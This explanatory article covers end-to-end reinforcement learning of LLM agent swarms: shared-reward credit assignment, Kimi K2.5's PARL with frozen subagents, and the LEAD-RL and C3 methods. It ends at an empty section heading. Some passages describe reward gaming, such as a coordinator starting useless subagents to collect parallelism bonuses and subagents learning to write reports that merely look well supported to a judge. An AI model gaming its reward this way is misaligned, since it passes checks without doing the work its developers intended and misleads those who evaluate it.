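# What speeds and what delays training agent swarms end to end

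## How a team of language-model agents is trained on its result

An agent swarm is a group of language-model agents that work on one task at the same time. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when software lets it act in steps, writing a command such as a web search or a program to run, getting the result back as text and continuing from there. The software around the agents, called the harness, supplies the tools, carries messages and sets the rules for how agents interact. Many swarms have a coordinator, an agent that divides the task, starts other agents (subagents) on the parts and collects their results. Others have no leader and consist of copies of one model that can message each other.

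Developers build swarms because some work can be split among agents that run at the same time. Ten agents can search ten archives in roughly the time one agent needs to search one. The total time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order.

A developer can build a team of language-model agents by taking models that were trained separately and writing instructions that make them cooperate. The developer can also train the team itself by letting it attempt many tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting the models' weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) so that good team results become more likely. Researchers call this joint or end-to-end training. The idea is old for game-playing programs but recent for language models, and little has been published on it so far. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys methods for working out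 which parts of a language model's output deserve credit for its result. Four of the 56 core methods in the survey, which runs to July 2026, deal with several agents.

### Whose weights change

After seeing how a team did, a developer can update the weights of all its agents, some of them or none. All three arrangements can use the same models, tools and tasks.

Prompting trains none of the agents. The developer assigns roles in written instructions, watches the team work and rewrites the instructions. This is quick because changing the division of labour takes a new paragraph of text and no training run. But the team's habits are only as good as the developer's idea of how a team should work. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) argue in *s³* that such designs often break down, with coordinators duplicating work, sending agents too many updates and failing to resolve disagreements between subagents.

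A developer can instead train only the coordinator and freeze the subagents, which still take part in every attempt but keep the same weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2.5 this way. A frozen subagent is then part of the coordinator's environment, much like a search engine. Training can improve the coordinator's decisions about when to start subagents and what to ask of them, but not how the subagents report back.

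Joint training updates the weights behind every agent. The agents may have separate weights, or they may all be copies of one model, so that every agent's actions contribute to updating the same weights. The agents in an s³ team are copies of one model, with no leader and no roles. Avalon-M1, also from 2026, trains a "CEO" agent together with the specialists it hires. Joint training is no longer expensive at small scale. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) includes a reproducible example that takes about five hours on two H200 chips and costs roughly $50.

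It is hard to tell from outside which arrangement a commercial product uses. In a second survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) treats Kimi as the clearest public case of a trained coordinator. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the parallel agents in their programming products, Codex and Claude Code, but the public documents Zhang read do not show whether either company trains the coordination, and that omission is weak evidence either way.

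### One update, step by step

Joint training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns to do the high-scoring ones more often. The usual method for language models is group-relative training, best known from the GRPO algorithm. Developers first used it to train single models to reason. The one change for teams is that it compares attempts by the whole team. Jha and colleagues train teams this way.

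1. The training system picks a task and has the team attempt it several times from scratch, eight times in s³. Each complete attempt, including everything every agent does in it, is a rollout.
2. A checker gives each rollout an outcome reward, R, which depends on the final result and ignores how the team got there. In the simplest case R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The whole team gets one number.
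3. The system computes each rollout's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the other attempts at the same task: A = (R − mean) / standard deviation, with the mean and the standard deviation taken over the group. Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.
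4. The system attaches that advantage to every token that any member of the team wrote during the rollout. It then changes the weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable, in proportion to A.

The last step trains only on what the agents wrote themselves. Instructions, search results and incoming messages serve as context and are not trained on. A message therefore counts once, as an action of its sender. This lets a team learn to communicate without a separate reward for it. If teams succeed more often when an agent sends a useful message, the tokens of such messages tend to get positive advantages.

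Training only the coordinator changes only step 4, where the update applies just to the coordinator's tokens. Prompting omits steps 3 and 4.

s³ averages over the tokens within each team before it averages over teams, so that a team that writes more tokens does not dominate the update. It also leaves out any token whose probability has risen or fallen more than fivefold between the version of the model that wrote it and the version being trained.

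Every agent in a winning team gets the same credit, +1.73, whether it found the answer or spent the whole attempt searching the wrong place. The hope is that these errors average out, because habits more common in winning teams than in losing ones gain credit on average, while habits equally common in both gain none. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang calls this even spread of credit a crude approximation that works for shorter attempts, but points out that in longer ones, dozens of correct actions can draw the same penalty as the one wrong tool call at turn 3 that preceded them. This is already a problem with a single agent, and in a team the penalty is also spread across agents.

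### When nearly every attempt fails

In step 3, if all eight attempts score 0, the mean and every advantage are also 0. The weights then don't change, so the developer has run eight rollouts without training the model.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains only failures with probability (1 − p)^G. For a team that succeeds 2% of the time, that is 85% for groups of eight (0.98^8) and 72% for groups of sixteen (0.98^16).

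| Success rate | Groups of 8 with only failures | Groups of 16 with only failures | Rollouts paid for per useful group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 104 |
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 54 |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 24 |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 14 |
| 25% | 10% | 1% | 9 |

Making groups larger mostly doesn't help. At a 2% success rate, it takes 54 rollouts on average to get a useful group of eight and 58 to get a useful group of sixteen, because about one attempt in fifty succeeds regardless of group size. Raising the success rate does help. Going from 2% to 10% cuts the number of rollouts needed for a useful group of eight to about a quarter.

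Groups of rollouts that don't change the weights waste more compute in swarm training than in most kinds of training because swarm rollouts are so long. Zhang cites one software-engineering set-up in which a single agent averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. Ten such agents would produce 1.3 million tokens per team rollout, and at a 2% success rate the developer would have to generate around 70 million tokens to get one group that changes the weights.

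Adding agents can raise or lower the success rate. On a task that any one agent can solve, four agents with a 2% chance each give the team a 7.8% chance, and the share of eight-rollout groups with only failures drops to 52%. The same number of solo runs would do as well, since eight rollouts of a four-agent team are 32 agent runs, and a group of 32 solo runs would also contain only failures 52% of the time. On a task where every agent has to do its part, the team's success rate falls as the team grows. Eight agents that each do their part 61% of the time succeed together only 2% of the time, so a team of fairly competent agents can start out in the worst rows of the table.

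To get fewer groups in which every team fails, developers can pick tasks of middling difficulty or first train the model to imitate successful examples, as Jha and colleagues did for one of their two tasks. Under a plain 0-or-1 reward, the model also learns nothing from a group in which every team succeeds. Jha and colleagues avoid that by deducting up to a quarter of the reward according to how many tokens the team used, so successful teams that use fewer tokens score higher. They don't apply the deduction to failures, since doing so would reward a losing team for giving up early. A group of eight failures therefore still has eight equal scores.

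### How much noise teammates add

Even if successes are common enough, giving every agent the same score still slows training, and a simple model shows by how much.

Suppose a team's score is the sum of its N agents' contributions, R = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N, and the contributions are independent with the same variance σ². The score then has variance Nσ². A simple way to test whether one agent's habit helps, such as checking a figure before reporting it, is to compare the average score of rollouts where the agent did this with the average of those where it didn't. If M rollouts are split evenly between the two groups, the difference between the averages has variance 4σ²/M when the agent's own contribution is visible, but 4Nσ²/M when only the team's score is. Using the team's score therefore takes N times as many rollouts for the same precision. A test that needs 200 rollouts for a lone agent needs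 2,000 for an agent in a team of ten.

That applies directly to agents with separate weights. Copies of one model do better, because each team rollout contains N samples of the same model's behaviour and the update pools them. With R measured from its average, the update from one team rollout is R × (s₁ + … + s_N), where sᵢ is the direction in which agent i's tokens push the shared weights. The typical size of such a push is v, and μ is the average of Xᵢsᵢ, the part of the update that carries information.

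The signal is the sum of the N terms that multiply an agent's push by its own contribution, which comes to Nμ. R has a typical size of √N·σ and the sum of the pushes has a typical size of √N·v, so the noise in their product is about Nσv. Both signal and noise are N times as large as for a single agent, so their ratio is still μ/(σv). A team rollout therefore has about the same signal-to-noise ratio as a solo rollout but uses N times as many tokens.

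Perfect individual credit would remove the penalty. If the system could measure each Xᵢ, the update would be X₁s₁ + … + X_Ns_N. The signal would still be Nμ, but the noise would be √N·σv, so the rollout would be as informative as N solo rollouts and take as much compute. Methods such as LEAD-RL try to remove part of the penalty by estimating what each agent contributed.

The model rests on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful for real swarms:

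- The derivation counts an agent's run in a team as costing as much as a solo run. If ten agents split a job that one agent would otherwise do alone, each writes less and the factor of N overstates the cost.
- Contributions are independent. Copies of one model are prone to the same mistakes, and if they tend to fail together the variance of the score grows faster than N.
- Each agent's effect on the score is small compared with the noise, and the variances are equal. A team with one decisive member and nine marginal ones behaves differently.
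- Contributions add. In s³ a team succeeds if at least one agent gets the right answer, which is nothing like a sum. An additive score also has no place for a message that is worth something only because a teammate acts on it, and this is a large part of what joint training is for.

Still, both formal analysis and measurement support the basic result. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) shows that noise grows roughly linearly with the number of agents when their variances are similar. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) follows *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) in splitting the variance of one agent's update into its own noise plus (N − 1) times the noise from each other agent, where N is the number of agents.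 Yang and Liu then measured this variance in a small game in which agents choose among resources and share the cost of congestion. It rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to 5,700 with 1,500, a 640-fold increase for a team 300 times larger, which is somewhat worse than proportional. The game lasts a single step, which made an exact measurement possible, and its agents were not language models.

When agents' contributions do not add, variance can be the wrong measure of an update's quality. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) analyses a cooperative game in which each agent picks one of two actions. As the number of agents grows, the variance of an update from one sample falls, but the chance that it points in the right direction falls exponentially. When a team rarely earns a reward, its updates are nearly always close to zero, so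 they have low variance but are useless for training. This is the all-failure problem again, and in such games it grows much faster than the additive model suggests.

### Earlier experience with games

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning had worked on shared rewards for well over a decade before anyone tried to train teams of language models. An early proposal, from around 2001, was the difference reward, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as the team's reward minus the reward it would have had without a given agent. This is a sensible way to define an agent's credit, but it requires working out how the team would have done without that agent, usually by running a simulation again for each agent.

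Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the extra simulations with an estimate. During training, a second network, called a critic, is given the whole situation and predicts the team's return for any combination of actions. To judge one agent, the method takes the predicted return for what the team did and subtracts a counterfactual baseline. This baseline is the average prediction over all the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Subtracting it leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged, because the baseline does not depend on the action the agent chose. In battles from the video game StarCraft, teams of three to five units trained this way won between 47% and 87% of games, depending on the scenario, which was 4 to 10 percentage points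 more than the same set-up with an ordinary baseline.

OpenAI used a simpler method to train the five agents that played the video game Dota 2. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a setting called team spirit blended each agent's own reward with the team's average. The developers ultimately wanted the agents to share rewards fully, but found that a lower setting early in training made the updates less noisy while the agents learned basic skills.

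*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tested PPO, a standard single-agent algorithm, with a shared team reward in four sets of cooperative games. In most of them, PPO matched or beat methods designed for teams, using a similar amount of experience. On a StarCraft map with 27 allied units, it won 94% of games, against 39% for QMix, which splits the team's value into one part per agent. In six football scenarios, PPO succeeded 66% to 95% of the time, against 3% to 16% for QMix. It appears that a team of 27 can learn from one shared score without a specialised method for working out what each agent contributed.

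In Yang and Liu's simulation of job scheduling in a data centre, PPO with a shared reward kept up with their own method for 2 agents but fell far behind for 5 and 10, despite training for two and a half times as long. Their method needs a mathematical model of an efficient system, and no such model exists for writing software or researching a question. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the shared reward is weak than that their method would solve the problem for language-model agents.

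The games result may not carry over to language models, for two reasons. First, Yu and colleagues' version of PPO had a critic with access to information from the whole game, which seems to have mattered most for the largest team. When the critic saw only what one unit could see, the win rate on the 27-unit map fell from 94% to about 70%. Group-relative training has no critic and uses only the average of the group. Second, the games take less compute. Yu and colleagues ran their experiments on a desktop computer with one graphics card, allowing up to ten million game steps per run on the StarCraft maps. A developer can therefore compensate for noisy updates by running more games, whereas a language-model team may need over a million tokens for each further attempt.

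## Kimi K2.5: training the coordinator and freezing its subagents

Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (February 2026) describes Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), the method used to train Kimi K2.5's Agent Swarm mode. In this mode, one agent divides a task among subagents that it creates.

The coordinator can search the web, browse and run code like any other agent, and it has two extra tools. One creates a subagent from a name and written instructions. The other gives a subagent a task, and the subagent later returns a single message. At launch, according to Kimi, a swarm could have up to 100 subagents and make up to 1,500 tool calls. In one demonstration, the coordinator received 24 hours of video-game footage in 32 files. It started 32 subagents, told each to analyse one file and save its notes under a given name, and then started nine more to cut clips for a web page.

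### What the training updates

During training, the subagents run on fixed checkpoints, copies of the model saved at an earlier stage. The coordinator receives each subagent's final message as an observation, and the update uses only the coordinator's own tokens. Moonshot makes the update group-relative by subtracting the group's mean score from each score, but does not divide by the standard deviation.

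A single agent struggles to finish the training tasks within its limits on steps and tool calls. Some tasks require searching many independent sources, some require following several lines of reasoning and then combining them, and others require reading long documents or downloading files in bulk. None of the prompts include an instruction to work in parallel.

Subagents use most of the compute in such a rollout, so Moonshot first trained the coordinator with small subagents and moved to larger ones later. For example, if a coordinator writes 20,000 tokens and each of its 20 subagents writes 50,000, the subagents produce 98% of the text. If a small model uses a tenth as much compute per token, using it for the subagents cuts the compute per rollout by 88%, so the same amount of compute can generate about eight times as many rollouts. Moonshot doesn't report the sizes of its subagents or the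 actual saving.

However, small subagents fail more often, which means more groups in which every attempt fails. The coordinator may also learn to give smaller or more redundant subtasks than a stronger subagent needs. Freezing the subagents does make it easy to swap in stronger ones. If Moonshot trained the subagents too, it would spend part of that effort on a small model it was about to replace.

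### What freezing fixes

Moonshot says it doesn't train the subagents because scoring only the team's result leaves it unclear how much each agent contributed, and because training becomes unstable.

Freezing the subagents prevents bad updates to them but helps the coordinator much less, because its score still depends on how well they happen to do. If an answer needs ten subtasks and each subagent gets its part right 95% of the time, a perfect plan still fails in about 40% of rollouts (1 − 0.95^10), and the coordinator is penalized for good decisions. More rollouts average this out, as with any shared reward, but frozen subagents don't become more reliable during training, except where the coordinator learns to instruct them better. If training raised their reliability to 99%, the perfect plan would fail only about 10% of the time.

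Stability is a stronger argument for freezing the subagents. When every agent learns at once, each has to adapt to teammates that keep changing. A coordinator might learn to have two subagents check every figure because one alone is careless, and this habit becomes wasteful once the subagents learn to check their own work. While the subagents' checkpoint is fixed, the same instructions keep producing the same kind of work. The subagents do change when Moonshot replaces small ones with large ones, and probably again after training, since those in Moonshot's tests are based on K2.5 and those in training were intermediate checkpoints. But a few changes are easier to adapt to than a change at every update.

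Moonshot published no run that trained the subagents along with the coordinator, so it has only reasoning to support its claim that freezing them makes training more robust. In its published training curve, accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rise smoothly. That is good evidence that a coordinator can learn with frozen subagents, but it doesn't show that joint training would have failed, and Avalon-M1 later trained nine agents on one shared reward.

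Moonshot AI had also argued for end-to-end training in *Kimi Researcher*, about a single research agent from 2025, because one model then learns planning, perception and tool use together, without a hand-written workflow. The same argument seems to apply to a coordinator and its subagents.

### The reward, term by term

PARL adds two temporary bonuses to the score for the result:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

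The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. The coordinator earns r_parallel for starting subagents and r_finish according to the share of subtasks they complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of these two bonuses.

The bonus for starting subagents is meant to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the coordinator goes back to doing everything itself. This can easily happen early in training. A coordinator that has never delegated will do it badly, so its delegated attempts score worse than its solo attempts and the update makes delegation rarer. Soon no attempt in the group uses subagents, and the coordinator never gets the practice that would have made delegation worthwhile.

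The coordinator can earn the bonus for starting subagents by starting many that have nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The bonus for finished subtasks makes this less rewarding than assigning useful work, because a subagent with a vague or impossible task is less likely to finish. Take illustrative weights of λ₁ = 0.2 for starting subagents and λ₂ = 0.1 for finishing subtasks, and suppose two attempts each start ten subagents, earn the full starting bonus and get the answer wrong. If all ten subagents finish in the first attempt and two finish in the second, the attempts score 0.30 and 0.22 respectively.

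Unlike a plain 0-or-1 reward, these bonuses produce an update even when every attempt fails, because failed attempts that delegated more or finished more subtasks score higher. The model then learns to delegate, but not necessarily well.

Neither bonus measures whether a subtask helped. A coordinator could hand out ten trivial subtasks, have all ten completed and receive both bonuses in full. Moonshot therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the result earns reward. It doesn't publish the starting values or how fast they fall.

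### Counting only the longest branch

Once the bonuses are gone, the coordinator needs some other reason to keep delegating, and the way Moonshot limits the length of an attempt supplies one. It counts critical steps, which follow the critical path through the work:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ (S_main⁽ᵗ⁾ + maxᵢ S_sub,i⁽ᵗ⁾)

An attempt consists of stages, numbered t. In each stage, the coordinator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents. S_main is the number of steps the coordinator takes in that stage, usually one, and S_sub,i is the number subagent i takes. Within a group, only the steps of the subagent that takes the most are counted.

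Suppose the coordinator runs one search, starts three subagents that need 12, 20 and 35 steps, and then takes one step to check the combined result. The three stages take 1, 1 + 35 and 1 critical steps, or 38 altogether, while the team takes 70 steps in total. The table compares this with other ways of doing the same 67 steps of delegated work.

| Division of the work | Steps by each subagent | Total steps | Critical steps |
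|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator does everything | none | 69 | 69 |
| Three unequal parts | 12, 20, 35 | 70 | 38 |
| Three nearly equal parts | 22, 22, 23 | 70 | 26 |
| Longest part split in two | 12, 20, 17, 18 | 70 | 23 |
| Unequal parts plus a useless subagent | 12, 20, 35, 30 | 100 | 38 |

With a limit of 40 critical steps, the coordinator can't finish this job alone but can finish it with three subagents, so delegating raises the score for the result itself. Dividing the work evenly leaves steps for more searches.

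The last row of the table shows a weakness in the measure. A useless subagent adds 30 steps to the total but no critical steps, as long as it finishes before the slowest subagent. The limit therefore encourages fast teams but does little to reduce the total number of steps they take. The measure also counts steps rather than seconds, so opening a short web page counts as much as running a program for ten minutes.

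### What the results show

Moonshot tested the swarm against a single K2.5 agent on three sets of tasks. WideSearch tasks require collecting large numbers of facts from many sources. The main score, item-level F1, combines the share of required items the agent found with the share of its reported items that were correct. BrowseComp questions take many steps of browsing to answer. The third set is Moonshot's own and includes bulk downloads, reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words.

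| Test | Single agent | Swarm | Step limit for coordinator | Step limit for each subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch (item-level F1) | 72.7% | 79.0% | 100 | 100 |
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | 15 | 100 |
| Moonshot's own tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% | 100 | 50 |

(Elsewhere *Kimi K2.5* puts the single agent's WideSearch score at 72.8%.)

The swarm was also faster. It reached an F1 of 30% on WideSearch in about a third of the single agent's time. At a target of 70%, it was 4.5 times as fast, because the single agent's time rose much more steeply with the target than the swarm's did.

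It's hard to tell how much of the gains comes from training the coordinator. Moonshot didn't test an untrained coordinator with the same tools, so the gains could come largely from having more agents. It also didn't give the single agent a matching budget. A WideSearch team with ten subagents can take up to 1,100 steps in total, and Moonshot doesn't report how many tokens either set-up used. The two set-ups also had different written instructions, and Moonshot designed its own tasks to favour work that can be split up.

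Memory is another difference between the swarm and the single agent. Each subagent has its own context window (the text a model can take in at once) and returns only its conclusions, so the coordinator's window fills slowly. The single agent had to fit everything into 256,000 tokens, and in the basic set-up a task that overran the window counted as a failure. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its history whenever the window filled up, its BrowseComp score rose from 60.6% to 74.9%. This simple change closed 14.3 points of the swarm's 17.8-point lead, though the swarm still scored higher and needed fewer critical steps.

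Moonshot published no such comparison for WideSearch, so some of the 6-point gain may also come from extra memory. When Moonshot tested its next model on WideSearch, it did manage the context by keeping only the latest tool results once the window filled, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6*.

These doubts apply less to the speed result, because running independent searches in parallel should save time even with an untrained coordinator. For the same reason, the speed result is weak evidence for PARL in particular.

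### What frozen subagents cannot learn

A K2.5 subagent reports to the coordinator in one message, which can decide whether the team succeeds. The message might leave out that a source was unreliable, or bury the one important number in a page of text. PARL doesn't make such reports less likely when the team fails, and it doesn't teach a subagent to stop early when it discovers its task rests on a mistake.

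The coordinator can make up for some of this by writing better instructions. In the video-game example, it told each subagent where to save its notes, which made the results easy to collect. Training can improve such instructions a good deal, but they only work if the subagent can already carry them out. If a subagent is poor at judging which of its findings are doubtful, asking it to list them won't make it good at this.

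Moonshot can still improve its subagents by training the underlying model on single-agent tasks and then freezing a newer checkpoint. This would help with searching, reading and programming, which matter just as much to an agent working alone. It would do less for skills that only matter in a team, such as reporting briefly to a coordinator that hasn't seen the sources.

### Whether K2.6 and K3 kept the scheme

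K2.6 kept PARL as its training method, according to Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm*, and raised the limits to 300 subagents and about 4,000 tool calls. Moonshot enlarged the swarm without starting to train the subagents.

There is less evidence for K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a help article that was online in August, tells users to select a model called "K3 Swarm" and still names PARL. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, also online that month, compares the swarm to a football team in which only the coach trains and the players stay frozen. But Moonshot may have carried some of this text over from earlier models. The *Agent Swarm* article claims a 3 to 4.5 times reduction in critical steps, the same range Moonshot reported for K2.5's running time.

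The technical documents don't establish whether Moonshot kept the subagents frozen when it trained Kimi K3. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on general, agentic and programming tasks, but not swarms. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's detailed account of the full report, adds that the training harness had a module for subagents and that Moonshot combined nine separately trained models into one. It doesn't specify whether the updates included the subagents' tokens. Moonshot probably kept the subagents frozen, since its help articles still describe the scheme that way and it hasn't announced a change.

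The swarm's lead in accuracy has shrunk on at least one test. NVIDIA's model card for K2.6 gives BrowseComp scores of 83.2% for a single agent and 86.3% for a swarm. Kimi's launch post for K3 reports 91.2% for a single agent, or 90.4% when the agent kept everything in a window of one million tokens, and includes no swarm score. A single agent with a better model and more memory thus scored higher than the earlier swarms on this test. For tasks like these, the case for training a swarm now depends more on shorter waiting times than on better answers.

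## LEAD-RL and other attempts to credit each agent separately

Moonshot froze K2.5's subagents partly because a team's score doesn't show what each agent contributed. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem with LEAD-RL, a method from November 2026 that trains a coordinator and its subagents together on research questions. A second language model decides which subagents receive the team's score.

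### How LEAD-RL trains both roles

The coordinator can search the web itself or send written briefs to several subagents at once. Each brief contains one limited objective, the relevant evidence so far and the open questions. Each subagent searches in its own context window and returns a report with findings, citations and remaining doubts. The same model, under different instructions, checks every report before it reaches the coordinator and the final answer before the team submits it.

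One question gave a few clues about a cricket match from the 1980s, including a very rare kind of dismissal, and asked how many extras the match had. The coordinator picked five candidate matches and assigned each to a separate subagent, all with the same checklist. Four subagents ruled out their matches, and the fifth found that its match fitted every clue, which led to the right answer. The other four reports didn't contain the answer, but they helped the coordinator settle on the right match.

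The coordinator and subagents share one set of weights. Each update uses 32 questions with four rollouts each, and a rollout can include up to 16 subagents. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, compares the final answer with a reference answer and scores the team 1 or 0. The coordinator's tokens get the usual group-relative advantage. The reward doesn't depend on how many subagents the team used or how long it took.

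If the subagents got the same advantage as the coordinator, training would often reward or punish the wrong behaviour. For example, a subagent that confidently names the wrong match gets positive credit if the coordinator notices the mistake and answers correctly, while one that correctly rules out a match gets negative credit if the coordinator ignores its report and answers wrongly.

LEAD-RL therefore has DeepSeek V4 Pro grade each report separately. The judge receives the question, the reference answer, the brief, the report and excerpts from what the subagent's tools returned. It doesn't receive the team's final answer, so its grade can't simply repeat the outcome. The grade determines what the subagent inherits:

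- Helpful reports give accurate, supported information that advances the research, which includes ruling out a plausible wrong answer. They inherit the team's advantage only when it is positive.
- Harmful reports make a confident and seriously misleading claim. They inherit the advantage only when it is negative.
- Neutral reports are all the rest, such as duplicated work, an honest but failed search or an unsupported guess that happens to be right. They inherit the advantage unchanged.

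A report also counts as neutral if the judge's stated confidence is below 0.8.

Suppose one of the four teams succeeds. Its advantage is +1.73, and each losing team's is −0.58. A misleading report in the winning team now gets 0 instead of +1.73, and a useful report in a losing team gets 0 instead of −0.58. LEAD-RL then divides the subagents' advantages by the number of subagents with nonzero credit, so that a large team doesn't produce a larger update than a small one.

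The rubric works partly like a reward, although Wu and colleagues describe it as a filter because no grade changes the team's score. Under shared credit, a habit equally common in winning and losing teams has an average advantage of zero (0.25 × 1.73 − 0.75 × 0.58). That average becomes +0.43 if the judge grades the habit helpful and −0.43 if it grades the habit harmful. Training therefore pushes subagents towards reports the judge approves of, even where they don't help the team win. The reference answer makes the judge harder to fool, but a subagent could still learn to write reports that merely look well supported.

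The rubric can't help when all four teams fail, because the subagents then have no advantage to inherit.

### What the ablations and benchmarks show

Wu and colleagues compared LEAD-RL with two simpler reinforcement learning methods on BrowseComp. All three started from the same model, which had already learned by imitating example runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Critical steps per question | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
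|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.5% | 403 | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Coordinator trained, subagents frozen | 70.4% | 422 | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| Both trained, shared credit | 71.0% | 323 | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 244 | 31.5% | 9.9% |

On BrowseComp, LEAD-RL scored 2.5 points higher than training with shared credit and 1.0 point higher than imitation alone. The benchmark has 1,266 questions, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points. LEAD-RL also trained for longer, with 60 recorded updates against about 35 for each of the other two. The accuracy gain is therefore weak evidence that separate credit helps.

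The evidence for efficiency is better. LEAD-RL needed 24% fewer critical steps than shared credit, although the reward includes no penalty for steps. Longer training doesn't explain this, because after 30 updates LEAD-RL's training rollouts took about 132 critical steps, compared with 226 for shared credit and 296 for frozen subagents. LEAD-RL and shared credit both had about 55% accuracy on those rollouts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the coordinator needs fewer follow-up searches when reports are reliable, but they didn't measure this.

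Shared credit also reduced the proportion of helpful reports from 27% to 21%, which is consistent with useful reports often being penalized when the team failed. LEAD-RL increased the proportion to 32%, but this result is less informative because the judge that measured it had also guided the training.

Accuracy was nearly the same with frozen subagents (70.4%) as with subagents trained with shared credit (71.0%), and joint training didn't collapse. These results give little support to the view that developers have to freeze subagents to keep training stable.

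The gains on all five benchmarks look much larger, because they include the imitation stage:

| Benchmark | Ling-3-Flash, before and after | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 58.0 → 73.5 | 58.3 → 70.0 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese web search) | 71.3 → 76.3 | 70.9 → 72.9 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 73.1 → 94.2 | 81.6 → 88.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, with tools) | 30.8 → 56.2 | 41.7 → 54.3 |
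| DeepSearchQA (questions with several answers) | 80.2 → 86.3 | 83.2 → 85.2 |

On BrowseComp, imitation accounts for 14.5 of the 15.5 points that Ling-3-Flash gained. Wu and colleagues don't break down the other four benchmarks this way.

Training as a whole taught Ling-3-Flash to use subagents. Before training, it scored 59.0% alone and 58.0% with a swarm. Afterwards, it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with a swarm. But three larger models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, gained 6 to 9 points from the same harness without this training, so a strong enough model can apparently benefit from subagents through prompting alone.

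### Credit as the difference between two outcomes

LEAD-RL relies on a judge's opinion of each report. Counterfactual credit, like the difference rewards used in games, instead compares outcomes. It takes the team's actual score and subtracts the score the team would have had if the agent had been absent or acted differently.

Suppose three agents have to work out a company's debt ratio. One finds the accounts, one calculates the ratio and one writes background that nobody uses. The team gets the answer right and scores 1.

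| Agent | Shared reward | Team's score without this agent | Counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Calculator | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Background writer | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the shared reward, the background writer's credit and blame only add noise. Counterfactual credit gives the writer zero every time.

In practice the scores are uncertain. Suppose the team gets a harder question right half the time, with or without the writer. Comparing one run with the writer to one without then gives the writer a credit of +1 a quarter of the time and −1 another quarter. The average credit is still zero, but its variance is twice that of the usual method, which subtracts the group's mean score. A single comparison can therefore be noisier than shared credit, and developers may need several runs to get a useful estimate.

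An agent's credit also depends on whether the comparison removes the agent or changes what it does. If the finder always finds the accounts, removing it lowers the team's score by a point every time, but replacing its message with another of its own messages leaves the score unchanged. Training makes some of an agent's possible messages more likely than others, so changing the message is the more relevant comparison.

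### Re-running the team from a saved point

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces C3, a method that changes a message and runs the rest of the task again. C3 saves everything the team has written up to a given message, then has the agent write several alternatives for that message. The other agents finish the task from each alternative, often several times. A message's credit is its average score minus the average score of the other alternatives. If one plan leads to success in three of four continuations and the alternative plan in one of four, the plans get credits of +0.5 and −0.5.

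These credits are right on average if the saved record contains everything that affects what happens next. They are also more accurate than a critic's predictions. On a two-agent team solving mathematics problems, C3's ranking of the alternatives, based on four continuations each, had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference that used more compute. A critic trained on the same kind of rollouts reached 0.29.

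With two agents, C3 saves compute because generating two plans with four answers each takes 10 messages, while eight separate runs take 16. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, C3 used 120 million training tokens, compared with 192 million for training with a critic and 214 million for training with a shared reward.

With messages limited to 512 tokens, C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, against 74.5% for the shared reward, averaged over five training runs each. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained model already scored 88.5%, and C3 raised that only to 89.5%. The shared-reward run reached 89.0% before it broke down late in training. So much of the 8-point gain at 512 tokens may come from learning to fit a solution into a short message.

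The method is less reliable for larger teams. Chen and colleagues tested four alternative opening messages for each of several teams, with four continuations per message, and checked whether two halves of the data ranked the alternatives the same way. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 for a two-agent chain, 0.15 for five agents and 0.01 for ten. It fell mainly because the opening message made little difference to the result in the longer chains. In the ten-agent chain, that message only restated the problem.

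The computation required also rises. Crediting every message in a ten-agent chain, with four alternatives per message and four continuations per alternative, takes 760 new messages, the same number as in 76 complete runs.

### Removing an agent

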